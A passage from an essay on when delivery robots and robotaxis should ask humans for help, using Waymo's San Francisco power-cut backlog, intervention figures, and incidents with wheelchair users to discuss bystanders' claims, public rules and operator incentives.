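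Even after demand returns to normal, the operators need about 24 more minutes to clear the queue. To prevent the queue, the company would need at least 100 operators on duty, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Otherwise, it has to make the robots ask 60 percent fewer questions during a power cut.

Under the deferral rule described earlier, most of these robots should stop waiting long before ten minutes have passed. But a robot can do so only if its maker allows it to continue without an answer.

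### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go.

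Some traffic signals went out as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

The sudden change after a quiet afternoon is what we would expect from the staffing example. With 40 operators, a rise in requests of up to 20 percent makes waits longer, but a larger rise creates a queue that keeps growing.

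The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, totaling at least 53 hours. They drove on by themselves after over 96 percent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so not all of the 53 hours was spent waiting for an answer.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to its blog post about the power cut, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). That figure makes the backlog rather puzzling. If half of those crossings had happened in a single hour, and each had prompted one question that took ten seconds to answer, about ten agents could have handled them all. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide two months later. Perhaps the answers took much longer than usual, the same cars sent repeated requests, or only a few agents were available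 for these questions. Waymo hasn't said in either account how many requests the cars sent or how long agents spent on each.

The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. City emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, but it also thinks busy staff left many incidents unreported.

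Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Turning away new passengers didn't free the cars that were already stuck. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a post about the event by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Agents who handle each car separately may then respond to one that can't move until the car in front does.

In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure". That description fits better than a failure of driving skill, because the cars already had a sensible rule for dark signals and usually followed it. As far as Waymo's account shows, their requests to remote staff concerned safety rather than a conflict of values.

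Some Waymo cars had to wait for confirmation, however long it took. The company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was much smaller. A check that delays one car by a few seconds can block a street when hundreds of cars request it on the same evening.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. In effect, someone at Waymo now decides once for the whole area, whereas agents used to confirm one junction at a time. This should work much better in a power cut, but a wrong decision could affect every car in the area.

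The company also says it can bring in more staff during a surge. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representative couldn't say how many it had hired for this, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. That should spare dispatchers another 53-minute call, but answering the hotline quickly won't by itself clear the queue of cars waiting for remote assistance.

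### What the intervention figures show

Delivery companies report that their robots need less and less help. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, said on December 2, 2026 that its robots in Seoul cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention. The company started with four robots in February 2025 and now has more than 20 (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level. One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three.

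Part of the improvement comes from operators no longer watching every robot continuously. The system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17 percent, even though the average distance per order rose by 17 percent. The company credits the new monitoring system. So asking only when necessary can make deliveries faster than constant supervision does.

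Measuring independence by distance can overstate it, though. The robots drive about 7,000 kilometers a month by themselves and roughly 56 kilometers with human help. But a robot covers no distance while it waits at the scaffolding for an answer. If the customer says "go around" and the robot then drives itself, the call might not lower the percentage at all. Lee's article doesn't explain how Woowa Brothers counts such calls.

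Whether one operator can handle 20 robots depends on how often the robots ask. If each robot made three 40-second requests an hour, the operator would be busy two-thirds of the time, and the average request would wait 80 seconds. For the average wait to fall to five seconds, each robot could ask only about once every two hours. Woowa Brothers may well have achieved a rate that low, but its fleet is only slightly larger than 20, so it hasn't yet shown how well the arrangement works with hundreds of robots.

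Serve, which runs more than 2,000 robots in the United States, announced in December 2026 that new software had cut supervisors' interventions by a third. Rojas (2026) also reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that the robots' speed in difficult, crowded places rose by more than 50 percent. In the staffing example, cutting interventions by a third would reduce the workload from 33.3 fully occupied operators to 22.2. But btw.media, a technology news site, found no published rate of remote assistance for Serve's deliveries, so the cut could be from three requests an hour to two, or from 30 to 20.

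The seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help. The senator's staff argue that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. Level 4 doesn't depend on how often a vehicle asks, so a high rate wouldn't disprove those claims. The rate matters more because a city could use it to estimate how many cars might stop together when the operators can't keep up.

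A count of requests could still mislead, since Waymo's cars often ask for help when they could have continued without it. Waiting time would be a better measure because it includes the delay to other people. California already defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help, and companies report these events to the state. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that, at a hearing on January 9, 2026, Waymo declined to reveal its figures for the power cut. Waymo released them three weeks later but still treats its regular reports as confidential. San Francisco's transportation agency wants the number, length and location of all such stops made public. That seems reasonable, since the stops happen on public streets and the city has to plan around them.

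### Fewer conflicts, or fewer that anyone notices

Kim Byung-oh, who leads robotics at Woowa Brothers, says the company has gradually transferred "decisions once made by people" to the system. By his description, software now makes those decisions, so falling intervention rates don't show that robots meet fewer value conflicts.

Some interventions involve no value conflict. A Serve robot in Los Angeles once froze because it was "thoroughly confused" by a pet baby goat, according to Fortune (2025). If better software recognized the goat, the robot would not need to call a human, and no one would lose a say in a value decision.

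Better maps can remove real conflicts. Woowa Brothers updates its maps with what its robots record on deliveries, including construction work. If the medicine robot's map shows the scaffolding before the robot leaves, the robot may find another street that takes no longer, so it doesn't have to choose between the customer and the queue. But if the other street adds 20 minutes, the conflict remains, and the route planner settles it by choosing a route before the robot reaches the pavement, where someone might have noticed the conflict.

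According to Rojas, Serve's new software replaces hand-written navigation rules with a single model that learned how to move from data. The model may drive faster through crowds because it predicts people's movements better and finds gaps it can use without bothering anyone. It may also have learned to leave people less room. Either change would reduce interventions and raise speeds, so Serve's two figures don't show whether its robots have become more skillful or pushier.

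Rojas also describes a widely viewed video in which a Serve robot in Los Angeles repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in the man's way. Measured by the number of remote interventions, this would count as successful independent driving.

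A company could learn more from the ensemble's log of disagreements, suggested earlier. Suppose that in January its robots make 300 calls per 1,000 deliveries, and the planners disagree about values 80 times. By December, the robots make 100 calls, but the planners, with the same range of weights, still disagree 80 times. The robots have become less confused, but they meet as many value conflicts as before. The company should check how many of those 80 cases went to a human or fell under a rule that someone had deliberately set. If that number has dropped from 60 to five, the software now settles 75 of the 80 conflicts without anyone having decided how it should.

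The ensemble will miss conflicts that its designers left out of the scores, so the company should also look at how people behave around the robots. The robots' cameras could count how many pedestrians step aside per kilometer on comparable streets. If interventions fall by a third while pedestrians step aside as often as before, operators are hearing about fewer of these conflicts even though they are just as frequent.

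## What is owed to the people the robot affects

Laitinen and Sahlgren make only one remark about people other than the user. They write that if robots affect the lives of others, perhaps those others "should have a say as well", in general and not only in hard choices. They don't develop the idea, but they seem right not to limit it to hard choices. A woman who has to step into the road to get around a robot is affected just as much when the robot's decision was easy, and the best-known complaints about delivery robots don't involve hard choices.

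The customer can't have this say on her behalf. The reason lies in the limits of normative powers, such as the power to promise or give permission:

1. A normative power binds only the person who uses it and people over whom that person has authority.
2. The customer has no authority over the people in the bus queue.
3. So the customer can accept a longer wait, but can't give up the queue's claims.
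4. So the customer may choose only among the options that remain once the robot has met those claims.

The first premise is too strong. If you buy a house, everyone else acquires a duty to keep out unless you let them in, even though hardly any of them gave you authority over them. You can impose that duty only because property law gives buyers the power to do so. So a person can bind strangers if a public rule allows it, but no public rule lets a customer clear a pavement. The closest is model legislation for US states, led by Amazon and FedEx, that gives delivery robots the legal status of pedestrians. But pedestrians can only ask a queue to make room; they have no power to order it to. Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues criticise the legislation in *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (2021).

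The second premise is true, but it proves less than it seems to. If the customer sent a friend to fetch the painkillers, the friend would say "excuse me" and the people in the queue would shuffle up to let them through. The friend has no authority over them and doesn't need any, because nobody on a public pavement has a claim never to have to move.

So the argument depends on what claims pedestrians have. A reasonable middle position is that they have a claim not to be endangered or obstructed by the robot, and that they can expect the company to distribute smaller nuisances fairly. The robot could hardly operate if every inconvenience violated a claim, but if only injuries did, the customer could send it through almost any crowd.

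### Drivers don't ask either

Human drivers routinely put pedestrians at risk without asking them. If that is acceptable, it seems odd to demand more of a robot the size of a cool box, which would do much less damage in a collision.

In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by other people. Without exceptions, this right would rule out nearly all driving. Hansson therefore allows people to impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

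Ordinary traffic arguably passes this test for most people. A woman who never drives still depends on buses, ambulances and shops that get their goods by road. Drivers need licenses and insurance, and although they don't ask her permission to drive, they have to obey speed limits that she can campaign and vote to change.

Delivery robots could pass the test too. They began delivering groceries in the English town of Milton Keynes in 2018. During the first pandemic lockdown in 2020, the fleet there grew from 30 robots to about 120, according to *Humans, robots and artificial intelligences reconfiguring urban life in a crisis* (2023). Someone who couldn't safely go shopping may well have gained from the robots, even if one sometimes got in the way.

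But Hansson's test applies to each person separately, so it isn't enough for the average resident to benefit. The Spoon reported that Starship Technologies robots blocked two wheelchair users, Alisa Grishman and Emily Ackerman, in Pittsburgh in the same month of 2019. A system that saves most people a walk but leaves wheelchair users stranded is unfair to them, even if the average risk is small.

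The comparison with drivers shows that a robot doesn't need permission from everyone it passes, but those people may still have claims.

### Limits on the robot's options

One way to protect third parties is to remove some options before anyone chooses. For example, if going through a gap would force someone into the road, the robot should never offer the customer that option.

A delivery robot obviously must not block curb ramps. In a 2019 essay for CityLab, Ackerman, then a chemical engineering student at the University of Pittsburgh, described crossing a busy four-lane street in her power wheelchair and finding a robot stopped on the ramp at the far side. The robot didn't move as the walk signal ran out, and she was still in the street when the traffic light turned green. She got out by climbing the curb next to the ramp, which is painful and could have left her stuck halfway.

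The university paused the robot trial. According to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*, Starship's spokesman said the robots were supposed to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that crossing. So the company already had a sensible limit, but the robot had the wrong information about the crossing. The Austin school bus case went wrong in a similar way. A limit that keeps people out of danger shouldn't depend on a single map. Starship could also have had its robots use their cameras to check for a lowered curb, or for someone in the road heading straight toward them.

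The robot endangered Ackerman by standing still. Driving away would have been much safer, even though engineers usually treat stopping as the safe choice when a robot is in doubt.

For the medicine robot, the maker could set limits like these:

- It may not wait in the narrow part of the pavement.
- It may not enter the gap if a wheelchair or pushchair is coming the other way.
- It may not go through if anyone would have to step into the road.

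If eight people only have to shuffle up, none of these limits applies, and the robot may take either route. The maker could forbid its robots to make anyone move, but then they would be useless on a busy pavement. Limits work well for serious harms but don't settle what to do about small ones.

### Weighing people's interests

A robot can weigh small burdens on other people against the customer's delay, but the result depends on whether it adds those burdens together. Suppose it does, and one person moving aside is as bad as two and a half minutes of delay. Making a queue of eight people move is then as bad as a 20-minute detour, and if there are nine, the robot should go around.

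The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, where he defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on the basis of what it does to individuals, not a total across many people. On this view, the robot should compare the customer's 20 minutes of backache with the burden on one person in the queue, which is worth two and a half minutes. The customer has the stronger complaint, and still would if 80 people were waiting for the bus.

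But contractualists ask whether people could reject a general principle, and a principle that lets robots through queues applies every day. Suppose a woman catches the bus there 250 days a year and a robot makes her move each time. This is as bad for her as about 10.4 hours of delay a year. A customer who orders every two weeks and always gets the 20-minute detour loses about 8.7 hours, so the woman now has the stronger complaint. If a robot makes her move only once a week, her burden falls to about two hours and the customer's complaint is stronger again.

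Going through the queue can therefore be fair once but unfair if robots do it regularly. A customer who answers a single call can't know how often the same people have already had to move. The company knows, or could find out from its delivery records, so it should have the robot count the disturbance more heavily for queues that its fleet disturbs often.

Serious dangers don't belong in this calculation. In June 2026, Waymo recalled cars that could drive at speed through freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: failing to recognize the zone and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Avoiding other hazards is a good aim, but a car shouldn't normally do it by driving fast through a place where people are working on foot. A limit would rule this out whatever the weights were.

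### Letting people speak for themselves

To weigh people's interests, a robot has to guess what they want to do, and it may guess wrong. On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a pavement in West Hollywood when he and a Serve robot collided. By Serve's account, a system meant to make the robot give way put it in his path instead.

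Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes the man, Chaney, as saying of the robot, "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks." When he sped up his mobility scooter to get around the robot, it stopped and he ran into it. Serve said its robots come to a full stop when they sense a pedestrian very close by, which it considers their fail-safe state. Chaney says the robot also backed into him afterwards, according to KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025). His scooter hasn't worked properly since.

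Two people who keep blocking each other in a corridor usually resolve it with a word or a wave. Chaney seems to have had no way to tell the robot to stay still while he passed. A stop button or a simple hand signal might have been enough, and would have been faster than a call to a remote operator.

The medicine robot could also ask the people in the queue, since they would have to move. It could stop a few meters short of the gap, where the pavement is wider, and ask "May I come through?" over a loudspeaker. If people make room, it goes through slowly, and if anyone says no, it takes the detour. This is roughly what the friend with the painkillers would do, and it takes about ten seconds.

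Asking aloud doesn't work for everyone. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer, writes that a delivery robot stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose and "stayed put", though she hoped it would detect a pedestrian and leave (Girma, 2020). She couldn't have heard a question from a loudspeaker or read one on a screen. So a robot shouldn't treat silence as agreement, and it should back away if it gets no clear answer.

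People in the queue may also disagree. It seems better to let any one of them turn the robot away without giving a reason than to take a vote, because a person outvoted seven to one may have a bad hip or a sleeping baby. If someone refuses, the customer waits another 20 minutes, which is acceptable for painkillers but not for an adrenaline injector. Some people will refuse for fun, and some shy people will move when they would rather not, but asking them is still better than having the customer guess how they feel.

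Speaking up afterwards can be much more unpleasant. Chaney's video drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks. He received death threats, and strangers accused him of staging the collision to sue the company. He said he only wanted to get from one place to another "safely and unimpeded". A company that waits for complaints will hear only from people willing to put up with this kind of treatment.

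Many people on the pavement are friendly to robots. In Milton Keynes, passers-by have helped robots that had fallen off the pavement, got stuck in a tight space or couldn't climb an icy slope. A 2022 study by Dobrosovestnova and colleagues looked at people who stopped to help delivery robots stuck in snow. Such help is kind, but it is also free labor for the company. People who help a robot don't necessarily agree to everything the robots do, and not everybody can help. The Starship robots in Milton Keynes weigh about 27 kilograms and can carry another 10, so a person on crutches can't easily push one out of the way.

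### Public rules

The robot can ask only the people who happen to be there. In a 2007 paper, the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the broader principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle has a circularity problem, because who is affected depends on what is decided. The medicine robot affects the eight people at the bus stop if it goes through the gap, but if it takes the detour, it affects people on another street, who don't know that anyone is considering sending a robot their way.

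Goodin argues that everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it. Taken strictly, this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything, which he accepts is impractical. Nobody could hold such a vote for each delivery, but a city council already represents most of the people who use its pavements, and it can make one rule for all deliveries. It could require robots to keep clear of ramps and give way in any gap too narrow for a robot and a wheelchair side by side. Visitors can't vote for the council, but they would still benefit from the rule.

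Goodin also considers alternatives to giving outsiders a vote, including compensating them. Anat Caspi, who directs an accessible technology center at the University of Washington, proposed something similar after the Pittsburgh incident. She told FreightWaves that companies should pay to use public walkways and share the data their robots collect about those walkways. Many pavements are cracked or broken, and a city could use the money and data to help repair them. That would help wheelchair users in general, but it would be poor compensation for someone stuck in the road in front of traffic.

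Holding a public meeting isn't enough. The best opportunity for residents of the Pittsburgh neighborhood to speak was a community meeting in August 2019, where they could question Starship's staff. Most of them hadn't yet met a robot, and the people who listened to them didn't have the power to stop one. A representative of the group that hosted the meeting told TribLive that the group had no responsibility for the robots. About two months later, a robot blocked Ackerman, and the university withdrew the robots only after she described her experience in a series of tweets.

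Bennett and colleagues, including Ackerman, interviewed 24 people, among them disabled residents, activists, city officials and company representatives, focusing on Pittsburgh and Seattle. They call for more democratic oversight when cities bring in this kind of technology, and for more accountability to people who encounter it without choosing to. They also point out that laws written to suit particular interests can create legal gray areas, and give the Amazon and FedEx legislation as an example. Whether a public rule is fair to people on the pavement therefore depends on who had a say in writing it.

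Chaney asked Serve to set up an accessibility council. The council would include people who know what it is like to share a pavement with a robot, and it could probably start work sooner than a new law could take effect. But a company's own council can only advise it, so a city would still need its own rules for ramps and narrow gaps.

The four methods suit different parts of the scaffolding case. Limits should come first, because no answer from the customer or the people in the queue can make it acceptable to force a wheelchair user into the road. A public rule can set those limits and how often robots may disturb the same people. If both routes are still allowed, the robot can ask the people in the queue, or rely on weights when nobody is there to answer. The customer chooses only if the people in the queue are willing to move, or if the burden on them is too small to require asking.

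### Bystanders also pay for the wait

Stopping to call a human looks like the considerate thing to do, but it has a price for the people nearby. Suppose 12 people a minute walk past the scaffolding, and a robot standing in the gap slows each of them down by four seconds. Going through the queue would make eight people move aside for five seconds each. These numbers are invented:

| What the robot does | Total delay to people on the pavement |
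| --- | --- |
| Goes through without calling | 40 seconds |
| Waits 30 seconds, then backs out and goes around | 24 seconds |
| Waits 90 seconds, then backs out and goes around | 72 seconds |
| Waits 90 seconds, then goes through | 112 seconds |

After 50 seconds of waiting, the robot has delayed people on the pavement as much as it would have by going straight through. If the customer takes 90 seconds to say "go around", the wait has delayed those people nearly twice as much as going straight through would have, even though the call was meant to spare them.

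The total also doesn't show how unequal the delays are. Most people can squeeze past the robot and lose only four seconds, but a man in a wheelchair who can't get past loses the whole 90 seconds or has to turn back.

Starship's delivery robots in Milton Keynes could request human control when something blocked their path, when they couldn't move, or when they identified a wheelchair. The last trigger is a good idea, because a wheelchair user usually has more at stake than other pedestrians. But a robot that stays put while it waits for an operator may block the wheelchair user, so it should move out of the way before calling.

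Emergency crews are even less able to wait. Within days of Chaney's collision, somebody in Hollywood filmed another Serve robot blocking a fire truck that was responding to a call. A robot should not need to ask a customer or an operator before getting out of a fire truck's way.

### When a police officer gives the order

A police officer directing traffic is affected by what a driverless car does, but unlike the people in a bus queue, the officer also has authority over it. When an officer signals the car to stop, it must obey, and neither its passenger nor a remote operator can waive the order.

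Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, 2026, one of them because cars that had stopped for a police hand signal might not stay stopped. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo had finished updating its cars by November 6.

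This may have happened because the software treated the officer like a traffic light, which matters only while the car can detect it. But if an officer tells you to wait and a truck then passes between you, you still have to wait until the officer, or somebody else with the authority, releases you. The car therefore has to recognize the hand signal and also remember who gave the order and what would end it.

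Two years earlier, Waymo (2024) had listed obeying a crossing guard among the "common scenarios" that its cars could handle. The cars may have handled most of these scenarios well, but an officer can stand in an odd place, walk behind a van or contradict a green light. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, adds the case of someone who waves a car through a red light but isn't a police officer. A remote operator could help work out whether the person is an officer, which is a question of fact. If the person is, the operator has nothing left to decide. If nobody can tell, the car should obey a signal to stop and be much more careful about a signal to go, because stopping for an impostor usually wastes a little time, whereas driving through a red light for one could kill somebody.

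The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes and followed California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. On November 5, three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 with a "traffic break", in which police cars weave slowly across the lanes so nobody can pass. A Waymo tried to overtake them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

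Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California. He writes that the first time he met one, he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He sees driving as a social activity as much as a matter of following rules. A car doesn't need to interpret everything the police are doing to determine that it should stay behind them.

Some third parties can't speak for themselves on the spot. A construction worker can't negotiate with a car approaching at 65 mph, and no passenger could accept the danger on the worker's behalf. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted for these workers by changing Waymo's permit on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

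The ban came late. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, though none caused a collision or an injury. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led Waymo to halt freeway rides in the state. Still, once the regulator acted, its decision covered every Waymo on every California freeway and did not depend on a car noticing a worker or an operator answering correctly. As of late November, Waymo was still working on a software fix for closed lanes, and the remedy in the meantime was to keep its cars off freeways.

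California's 2026 rules also let emergency officials direct a whole fleet at once by declaring a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must leave or stay out of. Companies that violate a zone risk permit restrictions or suspension, Sierra Daily News reports. Officials send the request electronically, and the company has to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

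This is better than having each car ask its operator about each fire engine. But a car at 35 mph covers nearly 1.9 kilometers in two minutes, so it could drive through the scene of a fire before the company's message reached it. A firefighter in the road still needs to be able to stop the car by raising a hand.

### What the person who answers has to gain

When a robot asks its customer whether to go through the queue, it is asking the person who gains most if it does. Going through saves the customer 20 minutes but makes other people move. Even an unselfish customer can favor going through, because they feel their own sore back but only read on a phone that eight people would have to move aside.

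A remote operator can see the people the robot affects, which helps, but works for a company that gets its money from customers. A late delivery may lead to a complaint or a refund, whereas a pedestrian who presses against a wet pole for five seconds to let the robot pass will hardly ever contact the company. Pressure to handle calls quickly may also push operators toward whichever answer ends the call soonest. Because an injury would bring bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, operators may be careful to avoid collisions but give little thought to inconveniencing people.

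In hard choices, this bias shows up only in the overall pattern, for example if customers say "go through" in 90 of 100 calls.

A company could look for this pattern by showing recorded cases to people who order deliveries and use the same pavements, without telling them whether they would be the customer or in the queue. The group should include wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. Suppose customers sent the robot through the queue in 160 out of 200 cases, while the group would have done so in 110. The gap would be a good reason to change the options customers get, though it wouldn't prove that any one customer chose badly. The company could offer "go through" less often at busy bus stops, or ask the people in the queue first.

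The company could hide how late a delivery is from operators until they have judged whether people have enough room. It could also exclude calls that involve pedestrians from its speed targets. These measures cost little, but the company has little reason to adopt them while nobody outside it can see the results. A city that licenses delivery robots could require the company to publish how often its robots go through queues, how long they stand in narrow gaps, and how many people complain.

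People should also have an easier way to complain than making a video that millions of people watch. Each robot could carry a phone number and a tactile label, and offer a text service for people who can't use the phone. The person who replies should be able to send the robot away immediately and pass the complaint to whoever sets the rules for that street. The woman at the bus stop could then report that a robot has made her move every morning this week.
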